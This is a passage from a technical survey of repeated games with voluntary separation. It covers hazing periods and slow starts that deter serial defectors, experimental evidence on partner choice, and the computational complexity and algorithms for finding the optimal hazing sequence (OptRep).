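- If only one defects, the defector has to cooperate in the next round. The victim cooperates with probability 4/9 and otherwise defects in return.
- If the victim does defect in return, the two swap roles. This continues until both cooperate in the same round.

A new relationship is worth 8.89, the most possible. A player who has just cheated can expect the same 8.89 from staying as from leaving, and so is willing to stay and accept the other's revenge. The victim can expect 10 from the next round on, as much as in an established partnership. Mutual cooperation begins in about the third round on average, as it does when a relationship starts with two rounds of defection, but less is lost before then, because the players earn 1 between them when one cheats the other and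 nothing when both defect.

The convention would do worse if partners separated after every defection. With the same payoffs, each new player would then cooperate with probability 1/3 in the best such equilibrium, and a new relationship would be worth only 6.67.

Vesely and Yang's construction reaches the upper limit when the loss from being cheated is no larger than the gain from cheating. When the loss is larger, whether anything comparable works is known only for particular combinations of payoffs and patience. For some payoffs, the best convention they found ends with partners taking turns exploiting each other forever. They suspect, but have not proved in general, that more complicated long-run patterns could not exceed their limits.

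In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) pointed to a mixture of strategies as another possible improvement. If everyone follows the same strategy, they need an initial period of trust-building. A mixed population can be more efficient because it can include players who start cooperating sooner. Players in these mixtures wait for different numbers of rounds, and partners separate if one starts to cooperate before the other.

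Some mixtures make everyone worse off. In a simple case from Ghosh and Ray, some players cooperate from the first round and stay with anyone who does the same, while others cheat and leave every time. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, the two strategies can coexist if a third of the people looking for partners are trustworthy. Trustworthy players don't need an opening phase, because the prospect of several bad encounters before finding another good partner is enough to keep them from cheating. But both kinds of player have an expected payoff of only 6.67, less than the 8.1 they would get if everybody waited two rounds.

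Information about past relationships can reduce the time that new partners need to build trust. In the model of Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012), a letter from a player confirming that a partnership had reached its cooperative phase has this effect, and players are willing to provide such letters even when doing so lowers their own payoff somewhat.

### Why new partners would skip the opening phase

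The main objection to all these plans is that two people who have just met would both gain by ignoring them. Suppose everyone waits two rounds before cooperating, so that a new relationship is worth 8.1. Ann and Ben meet and agree to cooperate immediately. Each now expects 10. Neither wants to cheat, because cheating yields only 2 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 9.29. The wait each would face with a new partner is enough to keep them honest, so they have no reason to wait with each other.

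Every other couple can reason in the same way. Once they all cooperate immediately, serial defection becomes worthwhile again and cooperation collapses. Gifts have the same weakness, since both partners would rather keep their money. Kranton recognized this problem in the 1996 paper and found that it disappears if new partners are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future.

In Ghosh and Ray's model (*Cooperation in Community Interaction without Information Flows*, 1996), some players are myopic. They care only about the current round, so they always defect. The others are patient, but nobody can tell who is who. Two patient players who meet therefore have their own reason to start with small stakes and raise them if both cooperate. A myopic player defects even when the stakes are very small, so one round is enough to separate the two types.

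Suppose that 60% of people looking for a partner are patient, with δ = 0.9, and that payoffs again grow in proportion to the stakes. Patient players do best by starting at 72% of full stakes, which makes a new relationship worth 8.66 to them. Most newcomers are patient, so a pair would gain by raising the first stake if both still cooperated. But at any higher stake, patient players would rather cheat and leave. At full stakes, they would expect 9.00 from cheating and 8.72 from cooperating. Ann and Ben could no longer skip the cautious first round, because neither would trust the other to keep the agreement.

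If fewer than half of newcomers are patient, patient players lose more from being cheated in the test than they gain directly from the test, so they make it as small as they can while still finding out who defects.

In their 2023 paper, Ghosh and Ray prove that in this two-type model the plan that suits each pair is also best for patient players as a group, even though a pair ignores how its own agreement affects what cheaters elsewhere can expect. If a better stable plan existed, any pair could adopt it while everyone else kept the old one. Its members would have even less reason to cheat than if everyone had switched, because a cheater would have to go back to the worse plan. So if no pair can improve on the current plan, it is already the best stable plan.

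However, such a plan exists only when there are enough myopic players (in the example, at least a third of those looking for partners). If their share were smaller, patient players would find each other so easily that a new relationship would be worth more than 8.89, and players would gain by cheating even in an established partnership. An additional waiting period would prevent this, but pairs would again skip it.

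Although uncooperative players can destroy cooperation under random matching, in relationships that anyone can leave they prevent pairs from undermining the arrangement everybody depends on. They do not raise the upper limit of 8.89.

The reply is convincing where many people are short-sighted, but it is less general than the objection. Its proof covers only two types of player, one of which is myopic and places no value on the future, and its measure of efficiency leaves out the myopic players' payoffs. When patience varies more widely, Ghosh and Ray expect partners to raise the stakes in several steps, losing the least patient players along the way, but they present this as ongoing research.

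Vesely and Yang reject the requirement that a plan should withstand renegotiation. They argue that players in large societies follow simple customs, and that allowing persuasion creates problems of its own. If Ben can persuade Ann to skip the opening phase, he can also cheat her and then make the same appeal for a fresh start. An agreement to trust each other immediately would then do very little to deter cheating. This is a fair criticism of assuming that partners can renegotiate at will, but it doesn't explain why two partners who expect to keep their agreement would go through an unnecessary wait.

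### Many partners at once

People often deal with several partners at a time, so someone who cheats can lose a whole network. In *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks*, Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica (2013) study agents who either cooperate with all their current partners or defect against all of them. Each agent can start a limited number of links, and any link can end after a round.

Defectors lose their partners every round, while cooperators gradually collect partners who also cooperate. Agents now build their networks slowly, but no single relationship has to start with low stakes. Depending on the payoffs, patient agents may all cooperate, all defect, or settle into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

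Sometimes cooperation survives only if cooperators turn down some proposed links at random. This makes it harder for everyone to find partners, but it can hurt defectors more, because they need new partners all the time.

### Partners who cannot leave early

Camera and Gioffré (2024), in *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, study partners who stay together for a fixed number of rounds, known to everyone in advance, and are then randomly matched with new partners. This arrangement falls between keeping the same partner permanently and changing partners every round. For example, employees at a consulting firm move from project to project.

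A player who is cheated early in a partnership can retaliate in the remaining rounds. A player who is cheated in the last round cannot, so cooperation in that round again depends on contagion. Camera and Gioffré propose a limited form of contagion. If someone cheats in the fourth round, for instance, the victim defects in the fourth round of every later partnership but still cooperates in the other rounds, so the cheating spreads only through fourth rounds.

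Victims are more willing to carry out this limited punishment, but it deters less. In a group of four with the payoffs used here, contagion required a discount factor of about 0.69 when partners changed every round. It requires 0.83 if partnerships last two rounds and 0.91 if they last four, because the punishment occurs less often.

A threat to defect in every round of every later partnership would be a stronger deterrent, but victims may not want to carry it out, because they can do better by cooperating with a new partner in the first round and cheating in the second. In one of Camera and Gioffré's examples, with 20 players, four-round partnerships and a loss of 6 from being cheated, the harsher threat fails once the gain from cheating exceeds about 0.32. The limited threat still works for larger gains if players are patient enough.

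They expect that letting people leave early would reduce cooperation in this setting, because cheaters could avoid retaliation and victims would also want to leave instead of punishing anyone.

### What people do when they can choose partners

Some features of informal markets fit the theory of slow starts. Ghosh and Ray cite a survey of rural credit in Pakistan in which lenders gave new clients small "testing" loans and interest rates within one district ranged from 80% to 200%. Studies in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar found that terms improved the longer a business relationship lasted. When political violence disrupted Kenyan rose exports, sellers cut deliveries to long-standing customers less than to others. These patterns fit more than one mechanism. Lenders might start small to learn whom they can trust, as in Ghosh and Ray's model, or because a small first loan makes default less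 attractive to a borrower they already understand.

In laboratory experiments, weak enforcement of debts led lenders to begin lasting relationships with smaller loans. In games where the stakes rise over time, people also cooperate more when they choose to start small themselves than when an experimenter sets the same stakes.

Experiments on the freedom to change partners have given more varied results. For *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) recruited 785 people online for 40 sessions. In each round, participants could pay 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100 units, or pay nothing. The network stayed fixed in some sessions and changed at random in others. In the rest, participants could make or break links, with 10% or 30% of all pairs coming up for a decision after each round.

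Cooperation declined over time in the fixed and random networks, and also when only 10% of pairs had a chance to change their connection. It stayed high when 30% did. Participants tended to drop defectors and connect with cooperators, so defectors lost partners.

In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012), groups of 24 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could propose and delete links. Cooperation increased greatly even when people could change their links fairly infrequently, and more frequent changes added progressively less. With standard payoffs, cooperators mainly avoided forming new links with defectors and seldom cut existing ones. When different payoffs made cutting a link to a defector more worthwhile, participants cut those links, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

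Neither experiment reproduces the serial defector's situation. Participants could learn how a prospective partner had behaved, so a bad record could count against a defector in the next relationship. They also had several neighbours and chose one action for all of them, so in a fixed network, retaliating against a defector also harmed innocent neighbours. Breaking a link punishes only the defector, which may be why it helped.

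Players in a fixed pair can already retaliate without harming anyone else, and the option to leave may weaken that threat. Camera and Gioffré argue that an exit option reduces cooperation, and cite two repeated-game experiments as apparent support, Wilson and Wu's *At-will relationships* (2017) and a 2020 study by Dorothée Honhon and Kyle Hyndman. These results are compatible with the network experiments because the effect of leaving depends on what punishment was possible before and on what the next partner can find out.

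*Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang et al., 2016) combined a prisoner's dilemma experiment with a model in which players could leave a partner who defected. Cooperation and defection both persisted. This result is closer to the theoretical mixtures of trustworthy players and cheats than to a population in which everyone follows the same opening phase.

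Vesely and Yang also mention an experiment they ran with Vivian Lei, in which many stable partnerships developed after one player had cheated the other. Their convention would produce this pattern, but it might also arise because people forgive a first offence.

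## What is the most cooperative outcome when partners can leave and restart?

Most economic models of slow starts deal with a particular game, such as the prisoner's dilemma or lending. Berker and Conitzer consider any symmetric two-player game with a finite number of actions. In their model, everyone agrees on one sequence of actions, and partners play it together, one action per round. If either partner does anything else, the other leaves, and both start the sequence again with new partners. Berker and Conitzer look for the sequence that gives people the highest payoff without anyone gaining by breaking it.

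### A game with three actions

Their main example adds an intermediate level of cooperation, C1, to the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows a player's own payoff for each combination of actions:

| Player's action | Partner plays C2 | Partner plays C1 | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 14 | 11 | 4 |

In a single round, D is the best choice whatever the partner does. Two partners who play C2 get 8 each, but either could get 14 by switching to D. A fixed pair could sustain C2 by threatening to play D forever after a defection, as long as the discount factor δ is at least 0.6. If players can leave, they can't sustain C2 from the first round, because a player could get 14 every round by defecting, leaving, and starting again with a new partner.

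For very patient players, only the average payoff per round matters. To test a plan, one can therefore work out what a player would average by breaking it at the same point in every relationship:

- **C1, then C2 forever.** A player who plays D in the first round and leaves gets 11 every round, which is more than 8.
- **D, then C2 forever.** A player who waits until the second round to cheat averages (4 + 14)/2 = 9, which is also more than 8.
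- **D, C1, then C2 forever.** Cheating in the second round yields an average of (4 + 11)/2 = 7.5. Cheating in the third yields (4 + 5 + 14)/3, or about 7.67. Waiting longer brings the average closer to 8, but never up to it.

Only the last plan is stable. Its first two rounds are a hazing period, and having to repeat them with a new partner lowers a cheater's payoff enough to deter cheating. Partners could play C1 several more times before moving to C2, but this would delay full cooperation for no benefit.

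### The stability condition

Number the rounds from 0. Let pₖ be what each partner gets in round k if both follow the plan, and let p*ₖ be the most that a player can get in that round by doing something else. A new relationship is worth V = p₀ + δp₁ + δ²p₂ + …. The plan is stable if, for every round k,

p₀ + δp₁ + … + δᵏ⁻¹pₖ₋₁ + δᵏp*ₖ + δᵏ⁺¹V ≤ V.

The left side is the value of following the plan until round k, deviating in that round and then starting again with someone new. The right side is the value of never deviating. The payoffs before round k appear on both sides, so the condition simplifies to

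p*ₖ + δV ≤ Vₖ,

where Vₖ is the value of the rest of the relationship from round k on. It is enough to check a single deviation, because a player who restarts faces exactly the same choices as before. If cheating one partner doesn't pay, cheating the next one doesn't either.

At δ = 0.9, the plan D, C1, C2, C2, … is worth 4 + 4.5 + 64.8 = 73.3. Once partners reach C2, staying is worth 80, while cheating and restarting is worth 14 + 0.9 × 73.3 = 79.97, so the plan is only just stable.

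No harsher punishment than leaving is available, because a cheater who faced a future worth less than V would leave too.

The victim could achieve the same effect by staying with the cheater and restarting the sequence. Berker and Conitzer point out that every stable sequence is therefore also an equilibrium for a pair who can't separate. But some equilibria for such a pair aren't stable when partners can leave. At δ = 0.9, a fixed pair can play C2 immediately because permanent D, worth only 40, is a much harsher threat than a new relationship worth 73.3.

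### What the best plan looks like

A stable sequence is optimal if no other stable sequence has a higher V. Some games have no stable sequence. Fleischmann and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors. If both players always make the same move, either can win the round by switching to the move that beats it, and no later loss offsets this gain. But any game in which some action is a best reply to itself has a stable sequence, since partners can repeat that action. In the earlier example, they can play D forever.

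Patient players usually have many other stable plans. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and van Veelen (2021), in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation*, prove that in symmetric games, if δ is high enough, players can sustain any repeating pattern of matched actions whose average payoff exceeds the minmax payoff, which is 4 here. To do this, they start each relationship with enough rounds of the action that holds a partner to the minmax payoff. At δ = 0.9, for instance, partners can play D for eleven rounds and then C1 forever. This plan is stable but worth only 43.1, so stability alone is little reason to choose it.

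Berker and Conitzer prove that if a stable sequence exists, so does an optimal one, though there may be several. This needs proof because infinitely many values can approach an upper limit without any of them reaching it. In any series of stable sequences whose values approach the limit, infinitely many have the same first action, since there are finitely many actions. Infinitely many of those have the same second action, and so on. The sequence made up of these shared actions is stable and reaches the limit, because rounds far in the future have little effect on V.

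*Cooperation among Anonymous Agents* also proves that every optimal sequence eventually repeats its highest payoff, called the goal value, forever. If a stable plan includes C2 in round k but returns to something worse later, replacing everything after round k with C2 raises the value of staying in round k by some amount x. It raises the value of a new relationship by only δᵏx, because a newcomer has to wait k rounds for the improvement. Cheating therefore becomes no more attractive relative to staying, and everyone is better off, so the original plan can't have been optimal.

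For sufficiently patient players, the goal value is the highest payoff that partners can get by playing the same action, which is 8 in the example. Reaching it may require more hazing than reaching a lower value, but the loss from the extra hazing is limited, while the higher payoff continues forever. The plan that ends in C2 is worth about 30 more than the best plan that ends in C1 at δ = 0.9, and about 300 more at δ = 0.99.

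### How much hazing is enough

As δ approaches 1, the value of every plan that ends in C2 grows without limit, so total payoffs no longer help choose among them. Berker and Conitzer instead compare plans by the difference in their values, and call two stable sequences limit-utility equivalent if this difference goes to 0 as δ approaches 1. For example, partners could start with D, D, C1 or with D, C1, D before settling on C2. Both openings lose a total of 11 compared with playing C2 from the start, and only the timing of the losses differs. At δ = 0.99, the two plans differ in value by about 0.01.

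For very patient players, then, the only thing that matters about the hazing period is its total cost. Let M be the highest payoff from matched actions. Each action has two relevant numbers:

- Its hazing cost is M minus the payoff when both partners play it. This is what a player gives up by playing it instead of the best matched action.
- Its threshold is the best deviation payoff against it minus M. This is how much a cheater gains relative to a round at the goal value.

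| Action | Payoff when matched | Best deviation payoff | Hazing cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| C1 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| C2 | 8 | 14 | 0 | 6 |

These numbers come from rewriting the stability condition. An endless series of M is worth M/(1 − δ). A new relationship falls short of this by all the hazing in the plan, and an existing relationship falls short only by the hazing still to come. Putting both into p*ₖ + δV ≤ Vₖ gives

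p*ₖ − M ≤ δ × (all hazing) − (hazing from round k on),

with later losses discounted in both brackets. As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches the hazing that the partners have already gone through. A plan that ends at M is therefore stable for all sufficiently patient players exactly when, before each action, the accumulated hazing is greater than that action's threshold.

The loss from restarting must exceed the gain from cheating, because the cheater gets the gain immediately and suffers the loss later. If the best deviation against C2 gave 15 instead of 14, C2's threshold would be 7. The cheater would also lose 7 by going through D and C1 again, but at any δ below 1 would value this future loss at less than 7, so cheating would be profitable.

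One can now build the best plan for the example step by step. No hazing has accumulated before the first round, so partners can only start with an action whose threshold is negative, which rules out C1 and C2. After one round of D, the accumulated hazing is 4, which is enough for C1 but not for C2. Partners can then move to C2 after one more round of either C1 or D, but C1 brings the total loss to 7, while D brings it to 8.

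No plan can do better than 7, because the total must exceed 6 and whole-number payoffs always add up to a whole number. Berker and Conitzer use the same fact to show that games with whole-number payoffs always have a smallest sufficient amount of hazing. Finding that amount is easy with three actions but can be hard with many.

### Players who are less patient

The limit is a good guide only when players really are very patient. At lower discount factors, the same game has different optimal plans:

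| Discount factor | Best opening before permanent C2 | Value of a new relationship | Value of C2 from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | D, D, D | 17.9 | 26.7 |
| 0.75 | D, D, C1 | 23.3 | 32 |
| 0.85 | D, D | 45.9 | 53.3 |
| 0.9 | D, C1 | 73.3 | 80 |
| 0.99 | D, C1 | 793.0 | 800 |

Opening with D and then C1 works only if δ is at least about 0.897. At δ = 0.85, a cheater's discounted loss from the two rounds of renewed hazing is 0.85 × 4 + 0.7225 × 3, or about 5.6, which is less than the gain of 6. Playing D in both rounds raises the loss to about 6.3. If δ is below 0.6, no amount of hazing can sustain C2.

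Fleischmann and colleagues note that, for a fixed discount factor, an action's threshold depends on when partners play it. We can no longer assign each action a single number and add up the hazing costs, so the method for finding the best plan in the limit doesn't carry over directly.

### Accidents and waiting

In the model, relationships end only when someone deviates, and nobody deviates by mistake. Suppose accidents also end a share e of relationships in every round. Cheating becomes more tempting because the relationship might have ended anyway. The stability condition then uses δ(1 − e) in place of δ, so accidents affect incentives in the same way as impatience. Even extremely patient players can use the opening D, C1 only if accidents end no more than about 10% of relationships per round. At 2%, the plan is still stable, but players have to repeat the hazing about once every 50 rounds,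 which lowers their average payoff from 8 to about 7.86.

If partners can't tell mistakes from cheating, they might do better to forgive some deviations, but in the example they can't forgive many. A very patient player gains 6 by cheating and loses 7 by restarting, so cheating would be worthwhile if partners forgave more than one deviation in seven.

In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu (2016) argue that where mistakes are inevitable, punishing a partner within the relationship can be better than leaving, because the pair can then return to cooperation. In their laboratory game, partners chose whether to make an effort and then saw only whether their joint project succeeded. It succeeded 98% of the time if both made an effort, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. Either could end the partnership, after which both received fixed payments. When both partners received the same payment,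 its size made little difference to how often people cooperated. Adding an exit with a low payment increased cooperation, contrary to Camera and Gioffré's reading of the experiment. Since nobody who left got a new partner, the experiment doesn't test whether hazing deters serial defectors.

The model is pessimistic about cooperation because it assumes that people find new partners immediately, when a wait between partners would also deter cheating. In the three-action game, if everybody had to spend one round alone with a payoff of 0 after a relationship ended, partners could play C2 from the first round whenever δ was at least 0.75.

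### Following one plan

Everybody also has to know the same sequence. Suppose one player has learned to start with D, D and meets another who starts with D, C1. In the second round, the first player gets 11 and the second player gets 0, and they separate, although neither meant to cheat. The model does not explain how a population comes to agree on a plan, or why it would choose a good one, since playing D forever is also stable. It also does not explain why new partners would go through the hazing when both would gain by skipping it.

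"Optimal" here means the best among fixed sequences in which both partners always take the same action. Other arrangements can do better, including some in which partners take turns. Vesely and Yang derived an upper limit on the value of a new relationship for arrangements that end in permanent cooperation. In this game, that limit is 8/(1 − δ) − 6/δ. At δ = 0.9 it is 73.33, barely more than the 73.3 from the optimal sequence. The gap widens as players become more patient but stays below 1.

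Partners might also use a visible trait, such as skin colour, to decide how to begin. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara describe a 2006 paper by Jan Eeckhout in which some pairs start cooperating earlier than others based on such a trait, and everyone does better than under the best plan that treats all pairs alike.

### Tolerating some defectors

All players in the model are alike and respond to the same incentives. In practice, some may be more honest or more impatient than others, and their partners may not be able to tell. Berker and Conitzer remark that tolerating a few serial defectors may then reduce payoffs less than hazing everyone.

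Suppose that most people are honest by disposition and play C2 from the first round, while a few always play D and leave. An honest player loses 8 by meeting a defector. If a share q of the people looking for partners are defectors, an honest player meets q/(1 − q) of them on average before finding another honest player, and so loses 8q/(1 − q). If q is below about 47%, very patient players lose less this way than the 7 they would lose to hazing.

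However, even a few defectors can make up much of the pool of players looking for a partner, because they return to it every round while honest players stay with their partners. If accidents end 2% of honest relationships per round and 1% of the population are serial defectors, about 27% of the pool are defectors. An honest player then loses about 3 units of payoff before finding a good partner. Tolerance loses less payoff than hazing until serial defectors make up about 3% of the population.

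This works only if honest people stay honest when cheating has a higher payoff. With 27% defectors in the pool, a serial defector averages about 11.3 per round, well above 8. If people chose whichever strategy had the higher payoff, defectors would grow to 60% of the pool. Honest players would then lose 12 before finding a good partner, so hazing everyone would be better.

The comparison can go the other way when there is less to gain from cheating. *Efficiency may improve when defectors exist* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2015) studies the prisoner's dilemma and finds a stable mixture of people who cooperate immediately and people who defect and leave. When the gain from deviating is relatively small, this mixture is more efficient than any equilibrium in which everyone spends time building trust. In the three-action game, suppose the best deviation against C2 gave 9 instead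 of 14. Defectors would then make up only 20% of the pool, and honest players would lose 2 on average. With hazing, they would lose at least 4, because every stable plan that ends in C2 has to start with a round of D.

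## How hard is it to compute the best stable outcome?

In the three-action game, a little arithmetic is enough to find the hazing period that gives up the least payoff when players are very patient. Berker and Conitzer call the general version of this problem OptRep. They prove that it is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve every case quickly, but they also give algorithms that are fast in practice.

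### The problem

Each action that partners could use for hazing has a hazing cost, which is a positive whole number, and a threshold, which the accumulated hazing must exceed before they can safely play it. Let θ be the threshold of the action that they will eventually repeat forever. Let Hₖ be the hazing accumulated before round k, tₖ the threshold of the action in round k, and H the total hazing. OptRep is the problem of choosing a finite sequence of actions to

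minimize H, subject to Hₖ > tₖ in every hazing round k, and H > θ.

In the three-action game, θ is 6 and the answer is 7.

OptRep is trivial in a prisoner's dilemma because partners can haze each other only by defecting. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, and T the payoff from cheating a cooperator. Russell and colleagues show that very patient players must begin with at least (T − R)/(R − P) + 1 defections, rounded down. With R = 1, P = 0 and T = 2, this gives the two opening rounds of defection found earlier. The problem becomes hard only when partners can combine several actions.

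### Why it is hard

Complexity theorists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Here, that length is roughly the number of digits needed to write down the game. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most experts doubt that any NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, but nobody has proved that none does.

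Berker and Conitzer's proof starts from unbounded subset sum, an NP-hard problem. The task is to decide whether whole numbers from a given list can add up to a target when each can be used any number of times. With 6, 9 and 20, for example, one can reach 44 (20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) but not 43.

To turn the question about 43 into a game, make the three numbers into hazing costs and set θ to 42:

| Action | Payoff when matched | Best deviation payoff | Hazing cost | Threshold |
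|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 19 | 6 | −1 |
| B | 11 | 19 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| Goal | 20 | 62 | 0 | 42 |

Partners can play A, B and C at any time, since their thresholds are negative. The total hazing must exceed 42, so it is at least 43. It can equal 43 only if some combination of 6, 9 and 20 adds up to 43. None does, so the best plan has a total hazing of 44. The same construction works for any list and target, so a fast algorithm for OptRep would also solve unbounded subset sum quickly.

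OptRep is only "weakly" NP-hard, because the difficulty comes from large numbers. If θ is a few hundred, a computer can easily consider every possible total. If θ has 20 digits, there are far too many totals, because each extra digit multiplies their number by ten while making the input only slightly longer.

Fractions make the problem harder. Berker and Conitzer show that OptRep with fractional inputs is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even if all the numerators and denominators are small. Multiplying the payoffs by a common denominator always gives whole numbers, but these may be enormous. If the denominators are the first ten prime numbers, the smallest common denominator is about 6.5 billion. Payoffs in dollars and cents avoid this problem because multiplying by 100 makes them whole numbers.

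### Keeping track of the total

Which actions partners can safely play next depends only on how much hazing they have accumulated, and the order of the earlier rounds makes no difference. An algorithm can therefore work with totals instead of whole sequences. Let W(h) be the lowest final total that partners can reach once they have accumulated h:

- If h is greater than θ, the hazing is finished and W(h) = h.
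- Otherwise, W(h) is the smallest value of W(h + c) among the actions whose threshold is below h, where c is the action's hazing cost.

The algorithm computes W(θ) first and works down to W(0), which is the answer. This is dynamic programming, which solves a problem by using the solutions to smaller versions of it.

Berker and Conitzer give a small example with θ = 10 and two hazing actions. Action A has cost 5 and threshold −1, and action B has cost 6 and threshold 4. From a start at 0, partners can reach only two other totals before they pass θ:

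| Hazing so far | If they play A next | If they play B next | Lowest final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15, finished | 16, finished | 15 |
| 5 | 10, which leads to 15 | 11, finished | 11 |
| 0 | 5, which leads to 11 | not safe yet | 11 |

The best plan is A and then B, for a total of 11. Choosing the safe action that adds the least to the total at each step would give A, A, A, for a total of 15.

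In the best plan, partners get a slightly lower payoff in the second round than in the first. If payoffs could never fall between rounds, partners could not play B after A, and the lowest possible total would be 15. So payoffs need not rise steadily in an optimal plan, although the last one is always the highest.

With n actions, the algorithm makes at most n comparisons for each total up to θ, so its running time is proportional to nθ. For 30 actions, this is about 45,000 comparisons if θ is 1,500 and about 30 trillion if θ is a trillion.

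### Putting actions in order

A hazing period can last up to θ + 1 rounds, so even writing out the solution could take too long. Berker and Conitzer avoid this by proving that partners can always reorder the actions in an optimal hazing period from lowest threshold to highest, playing all repetitions of an action together, without changing the total.

To see why this is safe, suppose partners play an action in round 3 and again in round 8. They can move the repetition up to round 4 because they had already accumulated enough hazing for that action by round 3. The actions in between now come a round later, with more hazing before them than they had originally. Partners can also move a low-threshold action ahead of a high-threshold one, since any total that meets the high threshold also meets the low one.

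It is then enough to decide how many times to play each action. Number the actions so that t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tₙ, leaving out any whose threshold is above θ, and let hⱼ be the cost of action j and rⱼ the number of times partners play it. If t₁ is negative, OptRep becomes an integer program, which means minimizing a weighted sum of whole-number variables subject to linear constraints:

minimize r₁h₁ + … + rₙhₙ, subject to

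- r₁h₁ + … + rⱼ₋₁hⱼ₋₁ ≥ tⱼ + 1 for every action j after the first, and
- r₁h₁ + … + rₙhₙ ≥ θ + 1.

In the example with A and B, this means minimizing 5r₁ + 6r₂ subject to 5r₁ ≥ 5 and 5r₁ + 6r₂ ≥ 11. The solution is to play each action once.

The ordering reduces the number of variables in the integer program to n, from about nθ (one for each action in each possible round). Integer programming is also NP-hard in general, but standard software solves many such problems quickly.

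### Settling for nearly the best

A plan that costs at most twice the minimum is easy to find. If some action that is safe in the first round costs no more than θ, partners can repeat it until the total cost passes θ. If every such action costs more than θ, the optimal plan is to play the one with the lowest cost a single time.

Berker and Conitzer also give an approximation scheme that can get as close to the minimum as one likes. For any ε up to 1, it finds a plan that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum:

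1. Find a rough answer as above, and call its total E.
2. Set aside the small actions, which cost at most εE/3. Round the costs of the others down to multiples of (ε/3)²E, which leaves at most about 9/ε² rounded totals to consider.
3. For each rounded total, record the highest true total that partners can safely reach with the larger actions. A higher true total makes more actions available later.
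4. Where the true total is still too low, add repetitions of the small action with the lowest threshold until it passes θ. Then choose the cheapest of the resulting plans.

To find a plan within 10% of the minimum, the scheme considers about 900 rounded totals, however large θ is. Its running time is proportional to n log n + n/ε². The plan may involve slightly more hazing than necessary, but it is stable because the scheme checks every threshold against the true totals.

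Not every problem that dynamic programming can handle has such a scheme. For ordinary repeated games in which players take turns to move, *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games* (2012) proves that no comparable scheme can approximate the total payoff of the best equilibrium unless mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token around a graph forever, one trying to raise the average payoff and the other trying to lower it.

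### Running times

Berker and Conitzer timed their algorithms on random games, averaging 5,000 trials for each data point. For each action, they drew the payoff for matching from the whole numbers between 0 and 30, and the best deviation payoff from the numbers between that payoff and a maximum that they varied.

With 30 actions, the dynamic program was faster than the integer program until the maximum deviation payoff reached about 1,500. Above that, the integer program was faster, since larger payoffs barely affected its running time. The approximation scheme slowed down as ε fell from 0.3 to 0.1. It sometimes sped up as deviation payoffs rose, because more actions then counted as small.

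These games are much easier than the worst case. Hazing costs never exceed 30, so partners who stop as soon as they pass θ lose at most 29 units more than necessary. If θ is 1,000, any such plan is within 3% of the minimum. Many of the games also have no stable plan. With 30 actions and deviation payoffs of up to 1,500, only about a quarter of games drawn this way have an action that is safe in the first round. If the averages include games with no stable plan, the crossover at 1,500 partly reflects how quickly each program detects that none exists.

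### Room for faster algorithms

The approximation scheme adapts a 1975 method for the unbounded knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable combination of items, with unlimited copies of each item available. Berker and Conitzer suggest that newer methods might also be adapted. *A Faster FPTAS for the Unbounded Knapsack Problem* (Jansen and Kraft, 2015) reduced the running time to about n + (1/ε²) log³(1/ε). Because this adds n to the term in ε instead of multiplying them, it would help mainly in games with many actions.

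Exact algorithms for subset sum have also improved. In *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time*, Jin and Mao (2026) solve the version where each number can be used only once. Their algorithm takes time almost proportional to the length of the list plus its largest number, regardless of the target. They note that an earlier algorithm achieves a similar time for the unbounded version, where numbers can be reused.

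This could help with OptRep when θ is much larger than the hazing costs, which is when the dynamic program is slowest. Subset-sum algorithms do not handle thresholds along the way, but they could be used once partners have accumulated enough hazing to play any of the actions. The only remaining problem is then to find the smallest sum that takes the partners past θ.

In 2025, Fleischmann and colleagues extended the dynamic program to partners who play different actions, which requires keeping a separate total for each partner.

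### Ordinary repeated games

Computer scientists studying repeated games without restarts have often measured payoffs by their long-run average, which ignores any finite period of hazing. By that measure, the problem is also easy when partners can restart. If at least one action is safe in the first round, they can repeat it until the total passes θ and then switch to the goal action forever. OptRep is hard because it also minimizes the one-time loss from hazing.

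In ordinary repeated games, the difficulty is often finding any equilibrium. For two players and average payoffs, *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find one in polynomial time. The algorithm first computes each player's minmax payoff by linear programming, then looks for a mixture of outcomes that gives both players at least that much.

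This approach does not work with three or more players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that when two players have to punish a third by randomizing independently, it is NP-hard even to approximate how low they can push the third player's payoff. The proof uses the problem of coloring a graph's nodes with three colors so that connected nodes have different colors. Two players each name a node and a color, and the third wins if they guess one of the nodes or if the colors conflict. On a graph with n nodes, the two players can limit the third's chance of winning to 1/n only if a valid coloring exists.

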